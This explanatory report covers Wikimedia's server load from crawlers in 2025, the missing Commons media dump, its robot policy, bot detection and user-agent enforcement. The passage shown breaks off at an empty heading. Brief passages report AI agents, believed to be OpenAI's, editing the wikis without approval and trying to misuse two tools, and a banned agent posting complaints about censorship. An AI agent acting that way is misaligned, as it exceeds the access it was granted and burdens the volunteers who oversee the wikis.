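# Wikimedia and AI traffic: from crawlers in 2025 to OpenAI's agents in 2026

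## How Wikimedia serves people and programs

The Wikimedia Foundation is the American nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. In April 2025 it warned that programs collecting material for AI were straining its servers. In October 2026 it said that AI agents, which it believes OpenAI operated, had edited its wikis without approval and tried to misuse two of its tools. Understanding either complaint requires knowing how the Foundation delivers a page and which rules apply to automated visitors.

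### The Foundation and its projects

Jimmy Wales set up the Wikimedia Foundation in 2003, two years after Wikipedia began. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by two of the Foundation's product managers, Petrillo and Müller, describes its work as hosting the infrastructure, raising money and building tools. Volunteers, not the Foundation, write the encyclopedia, in more than 300 languages, and make most of the rules about what goes in and who may edit. The Foundation had about 650 staff and contractors in 2025, and there were about 277,000 volunteers in 2024.

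Besides Wikipedia, Wikimedia's projects include Wikimedia Commons and Wikidata. Commons is a library of images, sound and video that Wikipedia's articles draw on for illustrations. It held 144 million files when *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) set out the Foundation's complaint about crawlers. Wikidata is a database of facts. Its entry for a city keeps the country, the population and the mayor in separate fields, so a program can pick out one without interpreting a sentence.

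Most of the Wikimedia Foundation's money comes from small gifts by individuals, according to its *Key reports* page, and much of that comes through banners on the wikis. Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025) reported record revenue for the year to June 2025 in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*. Relying on these gifts gives the Foundation a reason to care who visits. Readers may become donors or editors, but a program that copies an article uses the servers without bringing in either, unless whoever reuses the copy sends people back to the source.

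### What happens when someone opens a page

The Foundation runs a little over 2,200 servers of its own. They are in two core data centres in the United States, which hold all the data, and five smaller caching centres around the world, which hold copies. Most of the following account comes from engineer Effie Mouzeli's 2026 talk, *Running Wikipedia on bare metal, open source*, which describes the system layer by layer.

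When a reader in Brazil opens an article that other people nearby have read recently, the request goes to the caching centre in São Paulo, where a load balancer passes it to a randomly chosen caching server (Wikimedia Foundation, *MediaWiki at WMF*). That server runs three programs, one behind the other. The first, HAProxy, handles the encrypted connection and enforces limits on traffic. Varnish then looks for a copy of the page in the server's memory, and if it finds none, Apache Traffic Server looks on the disk. If either finds a copy, the server sends it to the reader without contacting the core data centres. Over 90% of requests end at this stage. The copy can be hours old. *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* (Mouzeli, 2025) shows a cache answering a request for the article "Reliability of Wikipedia" with a copy about 17 hours old.

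If nobody in the region has opened the article for a long time, São Paulo has no copy, so Apache Traffic Server forwards the request to a core data centre in the United States. A web server there passes it to MediaWiki, the software behind all the wikis, which gathers the data it needs to produce the page. MediaWiki looks first in the memory of the machine it runs on, then in a pool of memory that many machines share. If the data are in neither place, it queries the database, which runs on 270 servers and handles about 600,000 queries a second. The finished page goes back to São Paulo, where the caching server sends it to the reader and keeps a copy for the next one. Media files have their own caching servers, backed by a storage system instead of MediaWiki.

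The second request costs more to serve because it uses a long-distance connection and processors and databases in the core, while the first needed only a short read from memory or disk. The difference is tiny for one page, but it becomes a noticeable expense as the share of such requests grows.

That share stays low for human readers because they mostly want the same things at the same time. Mouzeli uses the rule of thumb that 80% of traffic goes to 20% of the content. A caching centre that holds that 20% can therefore answer most readers' requests, which makes even a sudden rush manageable. When the Vatican announced the election of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, traffic peaked at 800,000 requests a second, about six times the usual level, and the sites stayed up. This was harder than it looks because, as Petrillo and Müller point out, editors keep updating an article while the news is breaking,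 and every update makes the cached copies out of date.

A crawler that downloads all of Wikipedia requests obscure pages as well as popular ones. Mueller and colleagues say this is why crawlers' requests reach the core more often than people's do. If fewer than 10% of all requests get past the caches, then in the extreme case of a program that requests only uncached pages, each request would put more than ten times the average load on the core.

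Storing everything at the edge would not solve this. The same page exists in many variants, such as those for different languages and devices, and a cache treats an address with an extra parameter as a separate item. The media files take up petabytes. Mouzeli adds that cached copies have to be discarded and replaced whenever something changes, which happens constantly on a wiki.

### The routes to the content

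Programs can access Wikimedia's content in several ways, some of which cost the Wikimedia Foundation considerably more than others. As of December 2025, the Foundation's *Robot policy* ranked some of these methods and set limits on their use.

- Fetching pages. The program requests the same addresses a reader's browser would. This is cheap when a cached copy exists and expensive when it does not. The Foundation therefore asks operators to use only the plain address of the current article and to stay away from old versions and added parameters. It also asks for fewer than 10 requests at once and fewer than 20 a second.
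- APIs, the interfaces through which programs ask for data in a structured form. One of them, the REST API, returns whole pages or summaries that the caches can store. Another, the Action API, suits more particular requests, and programs can edit through it too. Its cost depends on the request. Operators who do not log in may send one at a time, and after any request that takes longer than a second they should wait five seconds.
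- Media downloads from Commons. These use a lot of bandwidth, so the policy allows two connections at a time and 25 megabits a second.
- Dumps, which are bulk files of a project's content. One download replaces millions of separate requests, and the policy tells operators to consider this route before any other.
- The Wikidata Query Service, which answers complex questions put to Wikidata, such as which large cities have a woman as mayor. The service has to work out the answer to a new question from the data, so a hard question can cost far more than a page.
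- Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for companies that need large volumes of content. It launched in 2021.

Wikimedia Enterprise is the only route on this list that brings in money. It reported revenue of $8.3 million for the year to June 2025, up 148% on the year before, against expenses of $4.4 million. By then, Oltrepier and colleagues note, the service had paid back the Foundation's initial investment. Its free tier, described on the *Enhanced Free API Accounts* page, includes 5,000 on-demand requests a month and bulk snapshots twice a month, which is enough to build a small product but far too little to copy Wikipedia page by page. The $8.3 million made up 4% of the Foundation's revenue, so donors still pay for nearly all of the servers that commercial crawlers use.

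### Free content on servers that cost money

An AI company does not need the Foundation's permission to copy an article, so the dispute over traffic is not about the right to copy. Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons licence under which anyone may copy it, change it and sell the result, provided they credit the source and pass the text on under the same terms. Files on Commons are either in the public domain or under free licences. The Foundation does complain that many reusers fail to give the credit the licence requires, but that complaint applies equally to a company that downloads a dump and makes no further requests to the servers.

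The Foundation's slogan for its position is "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." But a right to copy is of little use without somewhere to copy from. A contributor to *The Signpost*, the newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, raised this objection under the name HaeB when the paper reprinted the article by Mueller and colleagues. People who want Wikipedia's text in bulk can download the dumps. For the media files on Commons, HaeB wrote, the Foundation had offered no public dump for over a decade, and Enterprise did not appear to sell one. Yet in its guiding principles, the Foundation supports anyone who wants to set up a complete copy of a project elsewhere, whatever their motive, and promises to provide bulk copies. Volunteers call this the right to fork and regard it as a safeguard in case the Foundation ever goes bad. HaeB argued that shutting off mass downloading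 without a substitute would mean giving up that right.

Birgit Müller, who co-wrote the article, replied in the same thread. She agreed that a Commons dump might help researchers and developers, but doubted that it would do much about companies, which tend to want one tool that works on every website. Her team was also seeing crawlers take material that was already in the dumps or available through Enterprise. Her answer is strong for text, where crawlers weren't using a more efficient route that already existed, but weaker for images, because in April 2025 even a company that wanted to behave well had no way to get them in bulk.

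### Rules for reading and rules for editing

The Wikimedia Foundation sets the rules for programs that read the wikis, and volunteers set the rules for programs that edit them. The two sets of rules developed separately and work in different ways.

The oldest tool for controlling how programs read a site is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the parts that crawlers should leave alone. The Wikimedia Foundation tells operators to obey every line of it, but nothing forces them to. In a list of possible defences against crawlers, Mouzeli writes "One can only hope" under robots.txt.

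The user agent string is a short label that a program sends with each request to identify itself. The term is unrelated to AI agents. Bot operators are supposed to give a truthful label. It lets the Foundation's engineers tell programs apart, and any contact details in it let them write to the owner before resorting to a block. But the sender fills in the label, so it can be false. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic* page reports that malicious operators have repeatedly used the name of a well-known crawler to escape a ban. The usual remedy is for the real crawler's owner to publish the network addresses it uses, so that a site can check whether a request came from one of them, although this check doesn't identify the impostor.

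Unlike both, rate limits do not depend on goodwill. A server counts the requests from each client and, past a certain number, refuses more for a while with the error code 429, "Too Many Requests". A well-behaved program then waits for as long as the reply specifies. An operator who keeps evading the limits risks being blocked. The Wikimedia Foundation also reserves the right to block users in its API guidelines. Counting can fail when a crawler spreads its requests over thousands of addresses, because each address may look like a separate visitor making few requests.

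Volunteers govern editing, and each wiki has its own rules. The English Wikipedia's bot policy requires automated editing to be harmless and useful and its operators to act responsibly. The operator must get approval and run the bot from a separate account, which keeps its edits apart from the operator's own and shows other editors that a program made them. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, supervises this. The policy also covers scripts that help a person edit faster, though whether someone using such a tool counts as running a bot is a matter of judgement. In 2023 an editor quoted the relevant rule on the Bot Approvals Group talk page: the higher the speed and volume of the edits, and the less a human is involved, the more likely the community is to treat the process as a bot. Anyone in doubt should apply for approval.

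The software saves edits without requiring proof of any of this. Most Wikimedia projects let visitors edit without logging in. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* page says they can make up to eight edits a minute, a limit meant to slow down vandals. An unapproved bot that stays within that limit can easily break the editing rules until a volunteer notices. A handful of bad edits may add almost nothing to the load on the servers but still create work for volunteers.

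The two systems are linked in one way, because a bot that a community has approved also gets higher limits for its API requests. The Foundation thus relies on the volunteers' judgement in deciding how much traffic to allow.

### Crawlers and AI agents

Wikimedia's documents use "bot" both for programs that read and for programs that edit, which can confuse outsiders. A crawler, or scraper, is a program that automatically fetches many pages or files to copy their contents. It can overload a wiki and ignore robots.txt, but it does not change the articles. Crawlers are much older than the AI boom. Longpre's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* lists some of what depends on them, including Google's search results, Amazon's prices, historical archives and tools for people with disabilities.

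An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It might send web requests, fill in a form or edit a page. When it only looks things up, its requests can resemble a crawler's, and the rules for reading apply. Once it saves a change to an article, it is also an automated editor and needs the same approval as any other bot.

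The term "agent" does not specify how far a program acts on its own. After Wikipedia volunteers banned one agent in March 2026, complaints about the ban appeared under the agent's name. Its operator later conceded that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, as Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports.

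## April 2025: Wikimedia warns about crawlers

Wikimedia first complained about programs that only read its content. On 1 April 2025, Birgit Müller, Chris Danis and Giuseppe Lavagetto of the Wikimedia Foundation wrote on its blog, Diff, that demand for Wikimedia's content had grown significantly since the start of 2024 and that bots were driving most of the growth. The Foundation had raised the problem some months earlier in a draft of its annual plan, but the post reached a much larger audience. More than 200 media outlets picked it up, according to *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, the notes on Wikimedia Phabricator from a session at a Wikimedia developers' meeting in May 2025.

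According to the post, downloads of images and video were taking up more of Wikimedia's network capacity, and requests for rarely read pages were adding to the load on its core data centres.

### Media downloads and the Carter case

Mueller and colleagues reported that bandwidth used to download multimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024. They wrote that little of the growth came from human readers and most came from programs that copy the images on Commons to feed them to AI models. At the May session, staff added that the rise came from web scraping, not the APIs.

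The 50% increase applies only to media. By July, Petrillo and Müller had shortened it on their slides to a 50% increase in "bandwidth usage", which a reader could easily take to mean all of Wikimedia's outgoing traffic. The post also doesn't give the cost of the extra traffic.

Mueller and colleagues used the death of the former US president Jimmy Carter in December 2024 to explain why a higher baseline matters. His article on the English Wikipedia had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers can handle. Staff at the May session recalled over 30 million hits after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died in 2020, and they described such spikes as typical.

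This time, quite a few visitors also played an hour-and-a-half video of Carter's 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled from its normal rate. Caching is of limited help because the video has to travel to each viewer separately, even when the nearest data centre has a copy. A small number of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. The surge set off an alert, and the site reliability engineers relieved the congestion by rerouting traffic.

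The surge itself came from people, a point some press coverage missed. The heise online article *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* reported that the Foundation held AI scrapers responsible for the slow loading. Mueller and colleagues had made the narrower argument that crawlers were using up part of the Foundation's spare capacity for sudden surges every day, so less was left when this one came.

As an invented example, suppose traffic was 100 units in January 2024, crawlers then raised it to 150, and Carter's death doubled that to 300. Without the crawlers, the same viewers would have raised it to only 250, so a connection with a capacity of 275 units would fill up only if the crawlers were there. Even so, the viewers added 150 units and the crawlers only 50. The real proportions are unknown, since the 50% is for media over fifteen months and the doubling is for network traffic on one occasion.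 The engineers also solved the problem by rerouting traffic, which suggests that there was still room elsewhere on the network. The Carter case is good evidence that spare capacity had shrunk, but it doesn't show that crawlers alone could have filled the connections.

### The 65% figure

The post's most quoted figure is that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of what the Foundation calls its most expensive traffic, the requests that its caches cannot answer and its core data centres must handle. The gap arises because crawlers "just look at everything", as Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, put it in Marketplace's *When an AI internet search competes against a human internet search* (2025). *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect across the web and adds that such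 traffic also interferes with the content that people want.

The Foundation's engineers noticed the problem while migrating some of their systems. An ordinary browser downloads a page and then runs its JavaScript, the code that makes parts of the page work. Running it usually leaves traces, such as further requests to the server. A simple crawler downloads the text without running the code. The engineers saw that only a fraction of the expensive traffic behaved like browser traffic, looked more closely, and found that at least 65% of it came from bots.

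Whether a program runs JavaScript is a useful clue because it does not depend on how the program identifies itself. A crawler can easily put a popular browser's name in its user agent string, but running every page's code takes computing power. The clue can still mislead in several ways.

- A crawler can control a real browser, which runs the code as a person's would. The test then counts it as human. Wikimedia had trouble of this general kind soon afterwards. From about May 2025 it saw unusually high traffic that looked human, mostly from Brazil. After improving its detection, it found that much of the excess in May and June came from bots built to evade it, as quoted in NDTV's *Wikipedia claims human page views down because bots are stealing data*.
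- Some people switch JavaScript off or use browsers that don't support it. The test counts them as bots.
- The test reveals nothing about a program's purpose. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested AI services that look up web pages to answer a user's question, and found that none of them read content that appears only through JavaScript. A fetch on behalf of one curious person could therefore look the same as a fetch for a training set.

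Mueller and colleagues did not describe what their closer look involved, so it is hard to know how far they corrected for these errors. The words "at least" allow for disguised bots but not for people the test might mistake for bots, though there are probably far fewer of those.

It is tempting to combine the two percentages into a measure of how much more a bot costs than a person. Take 1,000 page views, of which bots make 350 and people 650, and suppose that 100 of them are expensive. If bots account for 65 of the expensive ones, then 65 out of 350 bot views are expensive, or about 19%. For people it is 35 out of 650, or about 5%. A bot's page view would then be about 3.4 times as likely to be expensive as a person's:

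(0.65 / 0.35) ÷ (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 3.4

The result is the same whatever number of expensive views one assumes, but it requires both percentages to describe the same set of requests, and they do not. The 35% is a share of page views. The 65%, on Petrillo and Müller's slides, covers bots "using all available access points", which would include APIs, and API calls are not page views. If much of the expensive bot traffic came through APIs, the true ratio for page views would be lower. It would also be lower, at about 2.3, if disguised bots brought the bots' real share of page views to 45% while their share of expensive traffic stayed at 65%. The 3.4 ratio therefore illustrates what the gap between the percentages could mean, and nobody at Wikimedia has published it as a measurement.

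Crawlers also made work for staff that the percentages don't measure. The Foundation had about 40 site reliability engineers, who had to keep blocking crawlers before readers noticed a slowdown. At the May session, staff compared this to whac-a-mole because new crawlers kept appearing after each block.

### No company named

Mueller and colleagues attributed most of the growth to bots collecting training data for language models "and other use cases", but did not give a breakdown between the two. Deckelmann told Marketplace that training was "largely what we think is driving it". Neither she nor Mueller and colleagues named a company. Deckelmann said that Wikimedia's licences allow training on its content, and that a scraper that goes haywire may simply be a mistake. Her main request was that operators identify themselves and give the Foundation a way to reach them.

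One reason the Foundation didn't name companies is that a name in the logs can be false, which makes it weak grounds for a public accusation. Another may be that the Foundation was negotiating. Someone at the session asked whether talks with large commercial operators had changed since the post. Staff replied that the post had changed "at least 2 or 3 conversations", because they could now point to a public account of the damage. They also said that companies that scrape in this way don't look good after the post, which suggests that they expected it to create some pressure even without names.

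The companies may not always have known what they were doing. Petrillo and Müller listed what the Foundation had learned about operators by July. Some ignored robots.txt, crawled links that Wikimedia explicitly excludes, and got around rate limits. New companies often had no idea what their traffic cost. At large companies, several teams might each download the same data without knowing about the others. This duplication partly answers a question from Smallbones, a *Signpost* contributor, who wondered why bots would keep coming back to a collection that took 20 years to build and can't change much from one day to the next.

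The crawlers were scraping Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review platform as well as the encyclopedia, which also suggests that many of them were not selecting material carefully. Those two sites hold discussions of software faults and proposed code changes, with many thousands of links that a program can follow.

### Other open projects

Operators of open-source software sites had been making the same complaint for weeks. Drew DeVault (2025), in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, wrote on 17 March that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his working time each week on AI crawlers. SourceHut, the site he founded for programmers to store and share code, was having dozens of brief outages a week. The crawlers ignored robots.txt and requested the pages that are hardest to produce, such as the line-by-line history of files. They came from tens of thousands of addresses,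 mostly home connections, and each address made no more than one request in any period he measured, so a limit on requests per address would not catch them. Ryabitsev-Prime, who helps run the Linux kernel's infrastructure, confirmed that crawlers were taking up his time too.

Niccolò Venerandi's *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (2025), published by thelibre.news, described more cases that month. A crawler using addresses from the Chinese company Alibaba temporarily cut developers off from the code site of KDE, a desktop software project. The Fedora project, which makes a version of Linux, resorted at one point to blocking all of Brazil. GNOME, another desktop project, installed Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before the page loads. The site received 81,000 requests over about two and a half hours, and only 3% passed.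 The other 97% probably did not all come from bots, since one person reported waiting about two minutes on a phone, and requests from anyone who gave up would count as failures. DeVault's *You cannot have our user's data* (2025) shows that SourceHut had also adopted Anubis by mid-April.

The clearest figures in Venerandi's article come from Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals. When it blocked AI crawlers, its traffic immediately fell from 800 gigabytes a day to 200, saving about $1,500 a month. This is better evidence than a share estimated from logs because the operators could compare traffic before and after a single change. Unlike Wikimedia, some projects in the article also named companies. Dennis Schubert, who works on the social network Diaspora, found that a quarter of his traffic carried OpenAI's user agent string, 15% Amazon's and 4.3% Anthropic's. These strings can be faked,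 so some of that traffic may have come from other operators.

Museums and libraries had similar trouble. For *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Weinberg (2025) surveyed institutions with online collections in April 2025. Of 43 that replied, 39 had seen traffic rise recently, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Weinberg warns that institutions with a bot problem were more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. Few had tracked bots before a crisis, so many were judging the cause after the fact.

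A controlled measurement gives some support to the complaints about robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) observed 36 websites for 40 days and tested three increasingly strict versions of the file on one busy site. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, so the problem isn't limited to AI companies.

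### The missing media dump

A week after the post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that there was "really no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia when it offers a wide range of bulk downloads. But HaeB pointed out in *The Signpost* that this is true for text and not for media. HaeB also found it odd that the post never mentioned Wikimedia Enterprise, where the Foundation normally sends AI companies, and suspected this was because Enterprise had no image product.

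An outside mirror made image dumps roughly every month from April 2012, according to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where staff and volunteers track software work. The last complete set dates from December that year. A hardware fault stopped the work, and after the repair it needed a new setup because Wikimedia had moved data centres. Engineers had built regular backups of Commons by 2021, but Phabricator lists them as closed to the public and to anyone who wants to host a mirror. In the Phabricator task on backups, the engineers explained that they had left public dumps for later because the files keep changing and MediaWiki's permissions are complicated.

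One of the Foundation's researchers anticipated the demand from AI. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Produce image datasets* (2023), the researcher asked for help releasing images for people who build AI models, and called the lack of them a major gap in what Wikimedia shares. According to the request, the Foundation would need somewhere public to store the files and would probably have to run every image through computer vision models to remove unsuitable ones. Staff marked the request as high priority in December 2023. They then declined to prioritise it, put it on hold to wait for the Foundation's AI strategy, and finally moved it to the "freezer".

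Staff at the May session repeated Müller's argument that a dump wouldn't stop companies from scraping. The notes include the comment "Carrots without sticks won't work" and mention technical and possibly legal difficulties. The scraping of the bug tracker supports their argument, because a crawler that follows every link is unlikely to check for a dump. But it is hard to know how many operators would use a media dump, because none had been available since 2012. Even if most companies ignored it, a few large users switching to it would reduce the load.

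A participant at the session said Wikimedia Finland had once downloaded all of Commons to search for duplicate photographs and now had to do so again, which meant another three months and another petabyte of data. Staff suggested writing to the Foundation about the project.

This matters for the right to fork, and HaeB gave two examples of that right's practical consequences. In 2002 some of the Spanish Wikipedia's contributors left to start their own encyclopedia, partly over fears of advertising, and HaeB thinks the threat of another such exit is a major reason Wikipedia still carries no ads. Years later the Foundation went to court to defend the right to copy Wikitravel, a commercially hosted travel guide, into its own Wikivoyage.

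HaeB suggested working out how the new media download limit of 25 megabits a second would affect somebody who wanted to fork Commons. At that speed, a petabyte takes about ten years to download. Wikimedia Finland's figure of three months implies a speed about 40 times the limit. Müller said that the Foundation would allow exceptions for users who need more, and her colleague Jonathan Tweed wrote that it had no intention of blocking all image downloads. A fork of Commons would then depend on the Foundation's permission, even though the right to fork is supposed to protect volunteers against the Foundation.

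Tweed also said staff were still discussing whether to create new dumps or offer images at a limited rate. In August 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page offered bulk downloads of text, page histories, structured data about the files on Commons and much else, but it still listed no dump of the files themselves.

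## April 2025 to early 2026: limits, identification and paid access

The Wikimedia Foundation responded to the crawlers with a programme called Responsible Use of Infrastructure, part of its 2025–26 annual plan. In May 2025, staff described it as a carrot and a stick. Heavy users would get better ways to obtain content, and the Foundation would enforce limits on everyone else. The session notes on Wikimedia Phabricator list four tasks: identifying who was using the servers, building APIs that suited those users, giving guidance on reuse, and preventing abuse.

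The last three tasks depended on the first. To set a fair limit for researchers, for instance, the Foundation needed to know how much they were already downloading, which it couldn't measure until it could recognise their requests. Staff therefore planned a "trusted bots" programme and other ways to link more traffic to known accounts.

### The robot policy

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation replaced a robot policy that dated from 2009. The new version set limits on outside programs' use of pages, APIs and media. The Foundation counts requests to all its sites together, so a crawler can't multiply its allowance by visiting 300 language editions at once. It also wrote rules for its bug tracker and code sites, which crawlers had been scraping. Programs there may send one request at a time, at least a second apart, and must pause for 15 minutes if the server reports a fault. Tools that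 run on Wikimedia's hosting services for volunteers are exempt. When asked in May whether the policy was legally binding, staff said that it was, but that this probably depended on the jurisdiction.

The limits are generous for text. At just under 20 pages a second, a crawler can fetch about 1.7 million pages a day. It could copy the English Wikipedia's 7 million articles in about four days and the 66 million articles in all languages in under six weeks, based on the article counts in Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*.

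Media files are much larger, and a program may use only two connections and 25 megabits a second in total:

25 megabits a second ÷ 8 = 3.125 megabytes a second

3.125 megabytes × 86,400 seconds = 270 gigabytes a day

270 gigabytes × 365 days ≈ 99 terabytes a year

Pew Research Center estimated that the text and uploaded files for Wikipedia's articles totaled roughly 775 terabytes as of December 2025. At this speed, downloading them would take nearly eight years, and downloading the petabyte cited by Wikimedia Finland would take ten. Neither figure is an exact size for Commons, but a complete copy would be years out of date before it was finished.

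Smaller downloads are more practical. If most of the 775 terabytes consists of the 144 million files on Commons, the average file is a little over 5 megabytes, and a day's allowance covers about 50,000 of them. The policy also lets programs download ready-made thumbnails instead of the originals. Assuming 100 kilobytes each, thumbnails of every file on Commons would total about 14 terabytes and take less than two months to download at the permitted speed. A company training an image model on small pictures could therefore get most of what it wants within the bandwidth limit, but someone trying to preserve the originals could not.

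### Telling visitors apart

A server can apply such limits only if it can tell who is sending the requests. In slides presented to a July 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, Petrillo and Müller warned that bots are hard to tell apart because "anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'". A clumsy response to one bad crawler can therefore hurt every other program that reuses the content.

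The engineers had already used JavaScript as a clue to separate bots from people, since simple crawlers don't run a page's code. Under the robot policy, programs that send more than five requests a second should not run JavaScript or store cookies, which helps keep that clue useful. Crawlers that comply stay easy to recognise as bots, but an operator who wants to hide a crawler can have it run JavaScript and store cookies.

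The way a program opens an encrypted connection can also help identify it. The program first sends the server a list of the encryption methods and options it supports, and different browsers and software libraries send recognisably different lists. The server can condense the list into a short fingerprint. If the user agent string names a browser but the fingerprint matches a Python library's, the string is probably false. During the user agent enforcement described below, an engineer submitted a change to turn on one such fingerprinting method, JA3N, across Wikimedia's caching network. This method would not detect a crawler that controls a real browser, because the browser would produce a genuine fingerprint.

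The Wikimedia Foundation identifies crawlers by checking their IP addresses against lists that their owners publish, which it downloads daily. Each list must be on the domain given in the crawler's user agent string, so that an impostor can't supply its own list under someone else's name. The address ranges must also be narrow. An operator can't list all of Amazon's cloud, for example, because any other Amazon cloud customer could then pass the check.

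When the engineers checked where the traffic came from, they found that many of the names were false. Giuseppe Lavagetto, who co-wrote the April post, called this the "impersonators problem" in a 2025 technical presentation. *The "bigg" bosses*, by Kolbe, Bri and HaeB, quotes him as saying that most of the traffic labelled as OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers came from "a myriad of small and large cloud providers" and not from those companies. The same was true of all the major crawlers.

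This is why the large AI companies' share of the traffic remained unknown. Counting requests by name overstates it, because the count includes impostors. Counting only requests from the companies' published addresses gives a minimum. If 40 out of 100 requests bearing a company's name come from its published addresses, the company sent at least those 40, but it might also have sent others under a browser's name or bought data from a contractor whose crawler used no recognisable name. Lavagetto's finding neither rules this out nor shows that it happened.

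It also makes Diaspora's figure for OpenAI less reliable. A quarter of Diaspora's traffic carried OpenAI's name, but if impersonation was as common there as at Wikimedia, OpenAI may have sent less than half of that traffic.

Lavagetto told operators of other MediaWiki sites that "7 magic lines of code" would solve most of their crawler problems, and said that Wikimedia's method caused its real users no disruption. A longtime editor later reported broken images and map links. Lavagetto investigated and apologised, saying that the editor had probably run into a filter against a disruptive AI crawler. He said the filter had been the only way at the time to keep images loading for much of Asia and the Americas.

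### Enforcing the user agent policy

The Foundation had required programs to send a meaningful user agent string since 2010 but had rarely enforced the rule. According to an earlier Wikimedia Phabricator task to block unidentified programs, about 1,300 requests a second arrived with no string, and another 240 a second came from programs using the default name of the okhttp library. One program called itself "MyApp/01", an example name from a software manual.

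In August 2025 Wikimedia's engineers moved from occasional blocks to systematic enforcement. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy* sets out a schedule that lowered the limit on requests from each network address in steps, to give operators some time to notice.

| User agent string | 10 requests a second | 5 a second | 1 a second | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
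| None | – | – | 11 August | 18 August |
| Default name of a software library | – | 11 August | 18 August | 25 August |
| Command-line tools curl and wget | – | 11 August | 18 August | – |
| MediaWiki and related software | 11 August | 18 August | 25 August | 1 September |

MediaWiki was on the list because it sent a string that broke the policy, and its users couldn't change that string. The engineers acknowledged that they couldn't fully block it yet.

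The block disrupted several of Wikimedia's own services early on. People could no longer log in to Diff, the blog where the Foundation had published its complaint about crawlers, and the staff member responsible for it asked for two weeks' grace until developers were available. One of the systems that test new code stopped receiving updates. The block also affected the Commons app for Android, which puzzled its volunteer developers because the app had long been sending a proper string. Chris Danis, who had also co-written the April post, found that the app made requests through two separate pieces of code, only one of which sent the string. He wrote a draft fix, though he said he didn't really know how to program for Android.

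The enforcement had little effect on crawlers that pretend to be browsers. One developer asked whether an old app whose user-agent string resembled a browser's would still work, and an engineer confirmed that the new block was for libraries' default strings. The block therefore mostly affected people who had never set a name for their tools, including many volunteers. It still had some value, because once ordinary tools identify themselves, engineers have less unexplained traffic to search for disguised crawlers.

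Some databases combine their own data with Wikidata's by sending part of a user's query to the Wikidata Query Service. The software behind several of them couldn't set a suitable identifying string, so the block cut off their users. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Find a solution for SPARQL federation that is blocked* records that the engineers exempted the service and, after some negotiation, agreed to end the exemption on 18 February 2026.

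Before then, in January, a scraper overwhelmed the query service. The attack began at about 10:00 UTC, and at its height most queries returned errors. Around noon the engineers added a rule to block bots, which let the service recover. Total queries then fell so sharply that the engineers realised they were blocking too much, and they relaxed the rule about two hours later. When the scraper returned, an engineer restored the stricter version.

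One of the programs it stopped was AcgServiceBot, which sent two requests an hour. Its user agent string gave its name and a link to its code, in line with the policy. On 27 January its owner reported that it had failed for four consecutive hours with a message to respect the robot policy. The engineer replied that this had been the wrong message and that he had applied the block hastily because the service was completely down. He loosened the rules, found them still too strict, and loosened them again.

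AcgServiceBot sends only two requests an hour, so a limit on the number of requests would not have stopped it. The emergency rule was evidently based on signs of automation, which are easier to detect in a bot that identifies itself than in a disguised one. Identifying itself properly did not protect AcgServiceBot from the block, but it gave the bot's owner a strong case for changing the rules.

The end of the exemption in February broke queries that a researcher had written a year earlier to combine Wikidata with protein data. The researcher could not follow the discussion about why they had stopped working. Adding a name to the script did not help, because the requests to Wikidata came from a database server in between. Upgrading that server's software eventually solved the problem.

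In March 2026 the Foundation announced limits that apply across all its APIs and projects combined. Developers could get higher limits by identifying themselves. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the limits were set as high as possible to avoid affecting volunteers. The Foundation attributed the limits to high-volume commercial use and warned that a few very fast community tools might also reach them.

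In April, images from Wikimedia stopped loading for some users of Dillo, a lightweight web browser. They loaded again after one user set the browser to tell Wikimedia's servers which page had requested each image, as larger browsers normally do. In a discussion of the problem, the user guessed that the servers had started using this information to spot scrapers, but Wikimedia did not confirm this there.

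### Fewer human readers

Better bot detection also lowered the Foundation's estimate of its human readership. In October 2025 it reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months in 2024. The Foundation had missed the decline because it had been counting page views by the disguised bots, which seemed to come mostly from Brazil, as human.

The correction makes the comparison between 2024 and 2025 less certain. If the Foundation used the new method for 2025 but did not recount 2024, the 2024 total may still include some disguised bots. Suppose the old method counted 100 human views in 2024, of which 3 came from bots, and the new method counted 92 in 2025. The published decline would be 8%, but the real decline, from 97 to 92, would be about 5%.

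According to Pew Research Center, the Foundation attributes the decline to generative AI and to search engines that answer questions with AI summaries. Pew's own research gives this some support, since it found that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. The Foundation's annual plan for 2026–27 also reports fewer visits from Google. This evidence does not show how much of the 8% decline AI caused, because people may have changed their habits for other reasons in the same months.

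The Foundation depends on its readers for donations, so the decline and the crawlers are parts of the same problem for it. Its accounts did not yet show any damage by June 2025, but that record year ended too early for much of the effect to appear.

### Traffic and costs after April 2025

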